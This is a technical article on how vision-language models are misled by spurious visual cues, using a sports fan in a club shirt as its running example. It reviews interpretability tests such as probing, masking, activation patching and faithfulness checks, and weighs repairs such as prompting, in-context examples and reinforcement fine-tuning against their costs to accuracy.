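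A tester can run the same check on the shirt effect by blurring the background in every picture and recalculating the drop. If the drop shrinks from 16 points to 5, the shirt misleads the model mainly when there is a stadium behind it, and a report that gives only the 16-point figure will overstate the effect for supporters photographed at home.

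## Finding where in the model the error arises

Suppose that actor B, who supports player A's club, wears its shirt in a photograph. A model that can name him in a plain shirt now calls him player A. A good image pair shows that the shirt caused the error, but not where in the model it arose. There are four main possibilities:

| Failure | What happens to actor B | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder loses the target's details | The image tokens no longer distinguish his face from A's | Train a simple classifier on the encoder's output |
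| The language model doesn't use the details | The tokens distinguish the faces, but the name doesn't depend on them | Recover the detail from the tokens, then change it and see whether the answer moves |
| The cue outweighs the details | The face affects the name, but the shirt affects it more | Replace the shirt's tokens and see whether the name changes |
| Recall fails after correct recognition | The model names B but gets a fact about him wrong | Ask for the fact again with B's name in the text |

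The error can arise in more than one part of the model at once. If the encoder loses detail from a face, for instance, a shirt needs less influence to outweigh it. Most of the tests need access to the model's internal vectors. With a closed model, a tester can only edit the image, vary the questions and read whatever reasoning the developer shows.

### Testing the encoder by itself

If the encoder loses the difference between two faces, the language model can't restore it. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested an encoder separately in *Seeing What's Not There*, an earlier version of their SpurLens study. They passed photographs of HardImageNet's 15 classes through the encoder of Qwen2-VL (2024) and averaged each picture's vectors into one. For each class, they trained a linear classifier to decide from this vector whether a picture belonged to the class. They excluded the 100 pictures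 with the strongest cues and the 100 with the weakest from training, then compared the classifier's accuracy on the two groups.

The gap averaged about 6 percentage points, close to the full model's 5.9. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the encoder was largely responsible and that the language model played no significant role.

The full model's gap was barely larger than the one from random rankings. But HardImageNet's own ranking, which didn't involve picking the largest of many gaps, gave a gap of 5.8 points, so the effect is probably real. The harder problem is that the classifiers themselves could have learned to rely on the cues. A classifier trained on snowmobiles that mostly appear in snow may use the snow even if the encoder represents the snowmobile perfectly. The gap also shrank when the researchers trained the classifiers on more pictures without changing the encoder, so at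 least part of the gap came from the classifiers.

A tester can avoid this by balancing the training pictures. If A and B each wear the club shirt in half of his pictures, the shirt can't help the classifier tell them apart. If the classifier can still do so in new pictures, the encoder has kept enough detail of the face. If it can't, the detail may be missing or in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The classifier should use only the tokens over the face, because a face that fills four of 256 tokens contributes less than 2% of an average over the whole picture.

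### Hiding one region at a time

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi look for the regions that CLIP depends on. CLIP makes one summary vector for an image and one for a text, then scores how well they match. Their method has four steps:

1. A clustering program groups the image patches whose vectors are similar. One group might cover a bird and another the water around it.
2. For one group at a time, the method prevents the rest of the encoder from reading those patches in any layer.
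3. It measures how far the match between the image and the label falls. If the score is $s$ with the whole image and $s_k$ without group $k$, the drop is $\Delta s_k = s - s_k$.
4. It divides each drop by the total to get the group's share of the importance:

$$w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

The researchers then checked whether the image regions important to each wrong label overlapped more with the object or with the background. By this measure, the background drove 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs sorted into easy and hard backgrounds. Confusion between classes that look alike, such as chimpanzees and siamangs, accounted for 46.6% of errors on ImageNet and 60.4% on CounterAnimals. CLIP made more errors on the hard half of CounterAnimals than on the easy half, but the background drove almost the same share of errors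 in both. A drop in accuracy in an unusual setting is therefore weak evidence that the background misled the model.

These shares may still understate the background's effect. If an ape's face leaves two species almost equally likely, a little evidence from the trees can decide between them, even though the important region is still mostly ape. Hiding the background and checking whether the label becomes correct would be a more direct test.

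Dividing the image into object and background would be misleading for the fan, because his shirt is part of the object "person", so a tester would need separate masks for his face and his clothes. The result would also apply only to CLIP's summary vector, whereas a vision-language model usually receives the vectors of the individual image patches.

### Details that reach the language model but go unused

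A model can give an answer that contradicts the picture even when its image tokens contain the right detail. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *ORIC*, demonstrated this in *Seeing or Knowing?* by training a separate network to redraw the original image from a model's last-layer image tokens. They did this for Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025), Qwen3.5-4B (2026) and Gemma 4 E2B (2026).

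The network was trained only on ordinary photographs, so if the tokens had lost the extra leg, it should have drawn the usual number. The test pictures came from the set by Vo and colleagues that includes the five-legged puma. All three models had scored close to zero on the animals in that set. People who looked at the redrawn animals counted the altered number of legs in 93.4% of them for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for each of the other two models.

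The last layer's image tokens can't have produced the answer, because no later layer uses them. But the model computes them from the image tokens in earlier layers, so the information about the extra leg must have been available there too, and the encoder probably didn't lose it.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models failed to use what they had encoded. This is broadly right, but a model can draw five legs without counting them. The models may have been unable to count the legs, rather than having counted them and then answered from what they had learned about pumas.

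A second experiment compared images with sentences that stated the same unusual facts. On average, six models followed the evidence 73.9% of the time when it was a sentence and 45.7% when it was an image. When told to ignore the evidence and use general knowledge, they succeeded about 69% of the time with either. The models therefore had difficulty following the image. The comparison favours text, though, because the sentence states the fact outright, while the model has to work it out from the image.

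The study deliberately tested coarse properties such as colour, size and number. The redrawn pictures lost fine texture, and encoders are known to discard small details, so the result doesn't show that encoders preserve the details of a face.

### When the cue outweighs the target

A tester can measure a cue's strength by removing the target from the image. Hosseini and colleagues removed the patches that covered an object before the encoder processed the image, then asked the model whether the object was there. On COCO photographs, Qwen2-VL answered yes for 33.6% of the pictures with a strong cue and 14.9% of those with a weak one, compared with 5.5% for a black image. If a tester removes the patches over B's face and the model still names A, the rest of the picture is enough to produce that name. The test can't show whether the rest of the picture would also outweigh a visible face.

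Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, kept the target and broke the task into questions. In their example, a picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model must complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach." Without the picture, a model tends to choose volleyball. They compared cases where the model kept its wrong word after seeing the picture with cases where it switched to the right one. The table averages the published scores of four 2025 models: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

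| Stage | Example question | Correct when the wrong word remained | Correct when the picture corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the evidence | Is soccer being played in the image? | 81.8% | 91.6% |
| Connect it to the right people | Are the women playing soccer? | 83.6% | 94.3% |
| Reject the misleading cue | Are the women playing volleyball? | 24.1% | 57.8% |

The largest gap, 33.7 points, was in rejecting the misleading cue. Fang and colleagues consider this a critical stage, but the design exaggerates its importance. The right answer is "yes" in the first two stages and "no" in the third, so a model that tends to say yes will do badly only in the third. The third question is also close to the original task, so a model that has just completed the sentence with "volleyball" will probably agree that the women are playing volleyball.

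Models occasionally chose the wrong word even after answering every earlier question correctly. Across five models, the final answer was right in 90% to 98% of these cases. It was right slightly less often when the wording strongly favoured a wrong word, but many of the groups were small enough for chance to explain the difference. Fang and colleagues stress that their stages describe the task and needn't match the order in which a model processes it.

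For actor B, the questions would be "Is actor B in this picture?", "Is the man in the club shirt actor B?" and "Is the man in the club shirt player A?" Including pictures of A too makes "yes" and "no" correct equally often for each question. The tester should ask these questions in separate conversations, after the open question, because they mention the rival.

### Why an attention map doesn't prove the cause

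In each layer of a language model, *attention* lets a token take in information from other tokens. If token $i$ gives token $j$ the weight $a_{ij}$, and $v_j$ is the information that $j$ offers, the result is

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

An attention map shows which parts of an image a model weights most heavily. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025), the study that added foreign flags to pictures, includes such maps for Qwen3-VL-30B. In one, a Brazilian flag receives far more attention than the plate of adobo beside it. Irawan and colleagues say this shift in attention can directly explain the fall in accuracy.

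The map shows only the weights, but the effect also depends on $v_j$. In an invented example, a flag gets 60% of the attention and a dish gets 20%. If the flag's information pushes the answer towards its country with a strength of 0.1, and the dish's pushes it towards the right country with a strength of 1, their contributions are 0.06 and 0.20, so the dish has more than three times the flag's influence with a third of the attention. Later layers may also discard what an earlier layer took in, and a token over the flag may contain information from neighbouring patches.

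Agarwal and colleagues found that raw attention was a much poorer guide to the pixels CLIP needed on ImageNet than their own masking method was. They ranked pixels by importance, replaced the highest-ranked ones with noise in small steps, and recorded CLIP's accuracy at each step. A better ranking makes accuracy fall faster, which gives a lower score. Raw attention scored 0.383 and their method scored 0.181.

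Irawan and colleagues found that a few words in the prompt, including geographical terms, drew much of the attention to the image. When they removed these words, accuracy rose and attention moved back towards the item. This intervention is better evidence than maps alone, but removing words also changes the question, which could have caused both improvements. In one example with clothing, the new prompt turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

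Increasing attention to the whole image might not help either, because the model could attend more to both B's face and the club shirt.

### Swapping image tokens between two runs

*Activation patching* tests for a cause by changing the model's internal state directly. It copies some of the vectors from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. Cohen and colleagues used it on pictures from PopVQA to find out when the identity of an entity passes from the image tokens to the rest of the model. Their version, *cross-patching*, works as follows for a photograph of LeBron James and the Spotify logo:

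1. Run the model on the logo, ask it to identify the subject, and save the vectors of all the image tokens at one layer, such as layer 14.
2. Run the model on the photograph of James with the same question.
3. At layer 14, replace the image tokens with the saved ones. Leave the text tokens unchanged.
4. Let the remaining layers run and record whether the model answers "Spotify" or "LeBron James".
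5. Repeat this for every layer and for many pairs of entities.

By layer 14, the text tokens have had 13 layers to take in information about James. If the model still answers "Spotify", the information they took in from layer 14 onwards must have determined the answer. If the swap comes so late that the model answers "LeBron James", the text tokens had already taken in the information needed for that answer.

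In LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023), which has 32 layers, the answer switched abruptly at about layer 20. In LLaVA-MORE-8B, it switched at about layer 17 with a SigLIP encoder and more gradually, around layer 24, with a CLIP encoder. When the two entities were of different types, LLaVA-1.5-7B always named the inserted one for swaps up to layer 14.

Layer 20 is an upper limit, because the image tokens may contain James's identity much earlier than the text tokens receive it. To check, Cohen and colleagues froze the image tokens at an early layer, so that the text tokens received the same vectors until layer 20. When they froze the tokens from the start, the SigLIP version still named almost half of the entities it could normally name, and the CLIP version named more than 30%. The encoder's output already contained enough information to identify those entities.

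This result also complicates the explanation for failures of recall. Cohen and colleagues had suggested that models recognise an entity too late to retrieve facts about it. If so, the gap between answering from text and from an image should be smaller for entities that a model can identify early. The gap was slightly larger for these entities, at 0.182 against 0.154 with CLIP and 0.183 against 0.170 with SigLIP. The researchers suggest that the identity may be present early but still reach the text tokens late.

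The wrong answer itself can help locate the source of an individual error. If a model names B correctly but gives A's birthplace, the shirt may still be influencing the answer. If it gives B's own name or an unrelated town, it more likely failed to recall B's birthplace.

The important layers differ between models, so a tester can't assume that layer 20 matters in another model. Li and colleagues used patching to find where six models from 2025 and 2026 resolved conflicts between an image and general knowledge. In each model, a fairly narrow band of at most 12 layers was responsible, but its position varied. They had to fine-tune the models first because the original versions rarely followed both the instruction to use the image and the instruction to ignore it on the same example.

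### A proposal for the shirt

Cross-patching replaces every image token, so it can't separate the effect of the shirt from the effect of the face. Replacing only the tokens over the shirt could separate them. The experiment described below is a proposal, not a published experiment.

The tester needs two pictures of B that are identical except for his shirt, one with the club shirt and one with a plain one. The effect is easier to see in the probabilities than in the final name, which changes only when one man overtakes the other. A suitable measure is

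$$m = \log \frac{P(\text{A's name})}{P(\text{B's name})}$$

which is positive when the model prefers A. The tester runs the model on the club-shirt picture, replaces some of its tokens with those from the plain-shirt picture, and calculates how far $m$ falls.

| Tokens replaced | What a large fall in $m$ would suggest |
|---|---|
| Shirt only | The language model takes the misleading information from the shirt's tokens |
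| Face only | The shirt has already altered the tokens over the face |
| The same number of background tokens | The swap itself disturbs the model, or the shirt has also altered the background tokens |

If the tester swaps the face tokens where they enter the language model, any difference between them must come from the encoder, because the pixels of the face are identical in both pictures. The reverse swap, which puts tokens from the club shirt into the plain-shirt picture, is also useful. If the model then calls B by A's name, the shirt tokens are enough to cause the error.

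The tester can check whether the model isn't using B's face or the shirt is outweighing it by keeping the club shirt and replacing B's face tokens with those of a third man. If $m$ hardly changes, the model isn't using the face to choose between A and B. If $m$ was already positive and rises, the face favored the answer B but the shirt outweighed it.

Some tokens will cover both collar and neck and should form a separate group. In Qwen3-VL, the tester would also have to replace the extra encoder features that the language model's first three layers receive.

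### Comparing the target's tokens with and without the background

A simpler measurement shows how much the surroundings change the target's tokens. Vilas and colleagues, who showed objects in their scenes and alone on grey, compared the vectors over each object in the two versions. For the set $P$ of tokens that lie entirely within the object, they calculated

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\left(h_p^{\text{scene}}, h_p^{\text{alone}}\right)$$

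Here $h_p$ is a token's vector at a given layer. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaged over layers, stability was 0.57 in LLaVA 1.5-13B (2023) and 0.68 in InternVL3.5-14B (2025). Stability rose from early to late layers in LLaVA and fell in InternVL.

Both models were more likely to identify objects whose tokens were stable. After controlling for object size, an increase of one standard deviation in stability multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.1 in LLaVA and 2.5 in InternVL. This is only a correlation, since a distinctive object might have stable tokens and also be easy to recognise. Low stability also does not mean that the background made the object harder to identify. InternVL's tokens were more stable than LLaVA's, but only InternVL lost accuracy when the scene was removed.

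The tester would compare B's face tokens when he wears the club shirt with those when he wears the plain shirt. The patterned shirt that belongs to no club provides a baseline, since any change of clothes may alter the vectors a little. If the club shirt changes the face tokens much more than the patterned one does, the tester can use the face swap to check whether that change affects the name the model gives.

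### Do reasoning traces reveal the cue?

Some reasoning traces explicitly mention the misleading cue. Irawan and colleagues examined Gemini's wrong answers about pictures with an added flag or landmark. In one example, the reasoning starts with West or Central Africa as possible origins for a garment, then favours the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of the flag. In another, it treats a flag and a palace together as proof that a blouse is Romanian. When only a landmark is added, the reasoning sometimes dismisses the building as irrelevant and returns to the object.

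These traces fit the larger drop in accuracy that flags caused, but the researchers don't report how often each pattern occurred. They also selected only traces that ended in wrong answers, so we don't know how often a trace mentions the flag and still reaches the right country. A trace that leaves out the cue is even weaker evidence about whether the cue affected the answer, because in the earlier test with coloured polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rarely mentioned the marks on the image when it chose the answer they pointed to.

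In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) check a model's stated reasons by editing the picture. They ask the model a question, then prompt it to explain its answer. If the explanation is that an object is a racket because of its strings, they use an image editor to replace the strings with a solid surface and ask again. They use a program to check that the edit is mostly confined to the right area, and a language model to evaluate the new answer and explanation.

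The answer doesn't always have to change, because other details may still support it, but the new explanation must not mention strings that are no longer there. A model passes only if both its answer and its explanation fit the edited picture. Across 300 image-question pairs, the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), scored 0.60 out of 1, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. The score depends somewhat on which model picks the details to edit and judges the results. With the same image editor, Gemini's score fell to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3-235B in both roles. When two people agreed on whether a model had passed, the original judge matched them 94.3% of the time.

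A model may fail because it gave a false reason for its first answer or because it didn't notice the edit. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the explanation describes the model's internal process. The model also gives these explanations after it answers, so the scores may not apply to a reasoning trace written before the answer.

In the fan example, the method's main weakness is that it edits only the features named in the model's explanation. If the model calls B by A's name and its explanation cites the jaw, the procedure will change the jaw and leave the shirt alone. The tester should therefore change the shirt as well, whether or not the explanation mentions it. If changing the shirt changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention clothing, the explanation has left out a cause of the error.

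## Reducing the effect of misleading cues and checking the repair

Repairs range from adding one sentence to the prompt to retraining the model. A repair that keeps a fan's club shirt from misleading the model may also keep the model from using the shirt to identify an actual player, so a tester has to weigh each gain against losses elsewhere.

### A warning in the prompt

Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the instructions on SpuriVerse, their set of questions with misleading cues. In one, they told the model to think step by step. In the other, they warned it that "there may be some spurious features in the image" and told it to describe them, then answer without using them.

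| Model | Instruction | Original questions | Generated images with cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Answer only | 16.1% | 42.9% | 80.5% |
| | Step by step | 25.0% | 48.4% | 77.7% |
| | Warning | 41.9% | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B (2024) | Answer only | 35.5% | 29.8% | 69.6% |
| | Step by step | 33.1% | 38.2% | 70.5% |
| | Warning | 50.0% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | Answer only | 37.9% | 41.8% | 70.2% |
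| | Step by step | 37.9% | 48.8% | 74.7% |
| | Warning | 51.6% | 56.9% | 72.2% |

The warning raised GPT-4o's score from 16.13% to 41.94% on the original questions and lowered it from 80.48% to 78.55% on ordinary ones. Step-by-step reasoning helped less on the original questions and lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary ones slightly more. In the *ORIC* tests of objects in unexpected scenes, Li and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered the macro F1 of Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) from 79.55 to 78.46.

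GPT-4o's rise of almost 26 points overstates the warning's benefit. The original questions were selected from those GPT-4o got wrong, so any instruction that changes its answers will correct some of them. The warning raised scores by about 14 points for Llama and Qwen, whose errors were not used to select the questions.

The starting scores also vary. Yang and colleagues report 42.6% for Llama on the generated images in their main results, apparently using the same answer-only instruction that produced 29.8% here. The warning's gain is 23 points over the lower score but only 10 over the higher one. A tester should run the unrepaired model several times before attributing any gain to a repair.

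Whether the warning is worth having depends on how common misleading cues are. Let $G$ be the gain on pictures with a misleading cue, $L$ the loss on other questions, and $p$ the share of questions with such a cue. The repair raises overall accuracy if $pG > (1-p)L$, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

With the warning, GPT-4o gained 15.2 points on the generated images and lost 1.9 points on ordinary questions, so the warning breaks even when about 11% of questions involve images like the generated ones. The loss is small enough to be due to chance, in which case the warning's only drawback is a longer answer.

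The model still has to decide which features are misleading. In the image of the fan, it might discount not his shirt but the seats behind him, which are good evidence that he is a spectator. A more specific instruction, such as a reminder that supporters wear players' shirts, would avoid this problem, but it would only cover cues that somebody has thought of.

### Enlarging the detail that matters

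Another simple repair is to show the model a crop or an enlarged view of the relevant part of the picture. Sun and colleagues tried both on their altered images. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) gained 11.8 points from the enlarged view, and GPT-5 (2025) gained 4.5 from the crop. Using the better of the two views for each model, one of six open models gained half a point and the other five lost between 0.7 and 5.7 points.

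A tester needs more than one score, because the cue-following rate alone can make a repair look successful when it lowers accuracy. With the crop, InternVL3.5-38B (2025) gave the expected wrong answer 2.8 points less often, but its accuracy also fell by 5.7 points because vague and off-target replies rose by 8.5 points.

The researchers knew where each alteration was and placed the crops accordingly. In ordinary use, a program would have to find the right region first. For the fan, that region is presumably his face, though cropping to the face rarely helped models match photographs of people in *VLM²-Bench*.

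### Examples in the prompt

In *in-context learning*, the prompt includes solved examples and the model's weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues (October 2026) put up to 32 pictures, each with its question and correct answer, before the test question. The examples covered all possible answers about equally. Where possible, half were ordinary and half were edited to contradict expectations, such as the diamond-shaped stop sign.

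With 16 examples, five models of roughly 30 billion parameters improved by 9.7 to 30.3 percentage points overall. Gemma 4 31B (2026) rose from 75.2% to 86.6%, and Qwen3.5 27B (2026) from 44.1% to 74.5%. The table gives the change in percentage points for two sizes of Qwen3-VL (2025).

| Task | 32B, edited | 32B, ordinary | 235B, edited | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
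| Colour of an animal | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a sign | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position of one object relative to another | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain on edited pictures of 15.1 points for the 32B model and 27.2 for the 235B. Weighting the results for each task by the published numbers of pictures gives about 18 and 23 points instead. Either way, the gains were concentrated on the edited pictures, so the examples did more than teach the answer format.

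The repair did little harm except in counting, where both models got worse at ordinary animals. For the 32B model, the break-even share is 7.0/(32.6 + 7.0), or about 18%. The mixture of examples may be responsible, since many of them show animals with the wrong number of legs and could bias the model toward abnormal counts. That bias would help in this test, where 55% of the leg-counting pictures were edited, but would cause errors on ordinary photographs.

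Small models benefited less. With 16 examples, the 8B version of Qwen3-VL lost 11.5 points on edited pictures in the direction task. Examples also didn't reliably give models an ability they lacked. When the models had to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, accuracy fell for some numbers, including 10 and 15. Using 16 or 32 examples can also push the prompt past 100,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5 4B improved with four examples but declined with 16.

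For the question "Is this man a player or a spectator?", a tester could use 16 pictures of other men as examples: four players in club shirts, four players in training tops, four spectators in club shirts and four spectators in plain clothes. A club shirt would then not help predict the answer, so the model would have to use the seats, the pitch or the boots. For "Who is this?", examples of other people might lead the model to use faces, but they can't help it recognise a face it hasn't learned.

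A developer with access to the model's internal vectors can intervene more directly. Wang and colleagues used a tool to label each image token with an approximate word, then blocked the tokens whose words pointed to the expected answer, such as "peacock" in a leg-counting question. Without any examples, this raised leg-counting accuracy by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and 17.9 for Gemma 4 31B, and it worked better than blocking the same number of random tokens. The method is less suited to questions about names, because if player A really is in the picture, blocking the tokens that point to his name would also block the ones over his face.

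### Training on misleading pictures

Yang and colleagues also *fine-tuned* two models, meaning that they trained them further on a small set of questions. They divided SpuriVerse by cue instead of by picture, so that the test cues never appeared in training, and averaged the results over five random divisions. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025):

| Training material | Original questions, unseen cues | Generated images, unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
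|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 41.9% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 38.2% | 79.8% |
| Original questions | 45.6% | 45.1% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with cue | 78.4% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 64.6% | 74.5% |

Training on the generated images raised accuracy on the original questions from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered it by 14 points on ordinary ones. Llama-3.2-11B (2024) rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on the original questions and fell by almost 17 points on ordinary ones. Training took only about three hours on one H100 processor, and the generated pictures for the whole project cost $310.

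Based on the scores for generated images, this training gives a net gain only if misleading cues appear in more than 29% of questions. Adding ordinary questions to the training material lowers that threshold to 23%. Training on the roughly 87 original questions in the training portion gave Qwen a much smaller gain with no measurable loss, but Llama lost 7 points on ordinary questions after the same training.

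Yang and colleagues infer that the models learned a general skill of ignoring distractions, and testing on unseen cues supports this. But in every generated training picture, the cue pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could do well on similar pictures by learning to avoid whichever option the most striking feature suggests. That habit would carry over to unseen cues, and it would cause errors when the striking feature suggests the correct answer.

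The models may have improved partly by learning which answer letter is usually correct. Option B is correct for more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions, and Yang and colleagues don't mention shuffling the options before training. A model that learned only to choose B would score over 60% on the hard questions and get worse at ordinary ones. It wouldn't reach 78.4%, so the models must have learned something else too, but it's unknown how much of the gain would remain if the options were shuffled.

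*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) more narrowly targets the associations between particular objects and backgrounds that a model has already learned. Even if the removal affects nothing else, the model loses a helpful cue when the association is useful, as the one between pitches and footballers usually is.

### Rewarding right answers in unexpected scenes

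*Reinforcement fine-tuning* lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. Li and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B with 600 questions about whether an object was present, half with the answer "yes" and half "no". The model answered each question eight times and earned one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. A method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

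$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This number is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

After 15 training passes through the 600 questions on four H100 processors, macro F1 on ORIC-Bench rose from 79.55 to 82.79. Most of the improvement came from absent objects, which the model wrongly reported 15.3% of the time before training and 10.2% afterwards. It missed 25.5% of present objects before training and 24.1% afterwards, a change small enough to be due to chance. The training therefore made the model less likely to report absent objects that suit the scene, but hardly helped it recognise present objects that don't. Recognising actor B in a footballer's shirt is closer to the second problem.

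On two other tests, the model's score rose from 87.48 to 90.49 (AMBER) and from 69.37 to 69.81 (HallusionBench). There is no sign that the training hurt its performance, though a loss of a few points could go undetected with only 200 questions from each test. Li and colleagues didn't train a second copy on 600 ordinary questions for comparison, so something other than the unusual scenes may have produced the gain.

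### Rewarding distinctive clues

The repairs so far steer a model away from misleading evidence, but Min and colleagues (November 2026) tried to steer it towards good evidence. They started from the experiment with failed reasoning traces, in which inserting a clue raised recognition by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for a general description.

The ClueRL training method rewards a model for finding such clues itself. GPT-6.1 Sol proposes clues for each training picture, using the picture, the question and the correct answer. Filters then remove clues that aren't visible, that give away the entity's name, or that don't lead GPT-6 Luna to the right entity when it has the clue but not the picture.

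During training, the model answers each question eight times. GPT-6 Luna gives attempt $i$ two rewards: $r_i = 1$ if the answer is correct, and $c_i = 1$ if the reasoning trace states at least one of the approved clues. ClueRL turns each reward into an advantage, $\hat{A}_i$ for the answer and $\hat{A}_i^c$ for the clue, with the GRPO formula. It then combines them separately for each token $t$:

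$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \hat{A}_i + \lambda \dfrac{\bar{L}}{|S_i|}\, \hat{A}_i^c & \text{if } t \text{ is in } S_i \\ \hat{A}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of tokens that state the clue, $|S_i|$ is their number, $\bar{L}$ is the average length of an attempt, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the clue reward.

In an invented example, four of the eight attempts are correct and two state a clue. A wrong attempt has an answer advantage of −1, and an attempt with a clue has a clue advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73. The attempts average 2,000 tokens and the clue takes up 20, which gives a scaling factor of 100, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. If an attempt states a clue but ends in the wrong name, its clue tokens get a total advantage of −1 + 0.7 × 100 × 1.73, or about 120, while its other tokens get −1. The model learns to repeat the clue and drop the rest of the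 attempt. Without the factor of 100, the clue tokens would get only about 0.2.

Min and colleagues found that both the placement and the scaling matter. On held-out validation questions, Qwen3.5-4B (2026) scored 44.4% after ordinary GRPO and 47.9% after ClueRL. Spreading the clue reward over the whole attempt gave 43.1%, and removing the scaling gave 44.4%. They also chose $\lambda$ using these questions, which slightly favours the full method.

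The main test used three sets of identification questions, with none of the test entities in the training data. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| The model's own correct answers | 33.4% | 36.3% |
| GRPO, rewarding the answer only | 33.8% | 36.8% |
| Perception-R1, rewarding visual statements in general | 33.9% | 36.5% |
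| ClueRL | 34.5% | 37.7% |

ClueRL raised accuracy by 1.9 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. Ordinary GRPO achieved more than half of each gain, and the clue reward added the remaining 0.7 and 0.9 points. These gains are far below the 13.3 points from inserted clues, as one would expect, because the inserted clues were ready-made and went into traces that had failed, while a trained model has to find its own. Only 30.4% of the pictures in WorldVQA, one of the three sets, contained a clue that passed the filters.

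ClueRL changed the traces in the intended way. On WorldVQA pictures with a clue, Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a clue 63.2% of the time after ClueRL, up from 59.0%. Qwen3.5-9B had named the lake in one satellite picture as the Sea of Galilee because of its shape. After ClueRL, it identified rectangular evaporation ponds at the southern end and correctly named the Dead Sea.

Unlike SpuriVerse's fine-tuning, ClueRL did not reduce overall performance. Accuracy on questions that also required knowledge of the entity rose by 2.0 and 1.6 points, and scores on MMStar, a general test of answering questions about images, rose by 1.5 and 0.9.

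### Would a clue-seeking model resist a borrowed shirt?

The study doesn't show whether models that look for distinctive details are less likely to be misled by clothing, because the filters approved only clues that pointed to the right entity. The 13.3-point gain shows only that models can use good clues.

ClueRL might even make the problem worse. Suppose a training photograph shows a footballer in his club's shirt. The clue "red shirt with the club's badge and the number 7" is visible, doesn't contain his name, and could well lead GPT-6 Luna to him. It would pass every filter, and the model would be rewarded for mentioning it. A model that learned to rely on such clues would then give the wrong name for any supporter wearing the same shirt.

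The opposite result is also possible, because closer inspection may reveal the plastic seat behind the fan or the shape of his ears, and the answer reward still penalises a trace that ends in the wrong name. But that penalty teaches a model to rely less on shirts only if the training pictures include people wearing someone else's shirt, and footballers in celebrity photographs mostly wear their own.

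Two experiments would test whether models follow misleading clues and whether ClueRL makes them do so more often. In the first, a tester would take traces that correctly identify actor B in player A's shirt and insert a true but misleading detail, such as the shirt number, just before the model names him. As a control, the tester would insert a neutral detail, such as the colour of the wall. The increase over the control in the share of traces that switch to player A would measure how strongly models follow the misleading clue. In the second, the tester would run the grid of people, shirts and settings on the same model before training, after GRPO and after ClueRL. If the cue-following rate rises more after ClueRL than after GRPO, the clue reward has made the model more easily misled by shirts.

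### An acceptance test for any repair

A repair should pass on four kinds of material, using the same pictures and questions before and after.

| Material | For the fan example | The repair fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cues not used in training | Actor B in the shirts of clubs that were absent from training | The model still names the player |
| Pictures where the cue is correct | Player A in his own club's shirt | The model names him less often than before |
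| Pictures without the cue | A and B in plain shirts | Accuracy falls |
| Ordinary questions | A random sample from real use | Accuracy falls |

When checking a repair, the easiest pictures to forget are those where the cue points to the right answer. Yang and colleagues tested unseen cues and ordinary questions, but had no separate set in which the same cues were correct. Wang and colleagues included such pictures, since most stop signs are octagons, and those pictures showed the loss in counting.

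Consider a model that has learned to ignore shirts altogether. These scores are invented:

| Pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| B in A's club shirt | 62% | 79% |
| A in his club shirt | 95% | 80% |
| Both in plain shirts | 80% | 80% |
| Ordinary questions | 82% | 82% |

The second row shows that the repair lowers the model's accuracy on real players by 15 points. Without that row, the repair would look like a clear success. In a collection where nine out of ten people in club shirts are players, accuracy on the shirt pictures falls from 91.7% to 79.9%. By the break-even formula, the repair helps only if at least 47% of the people in club shirts are not players. That may be true of pictures that supporters upload, but not of press photographs.

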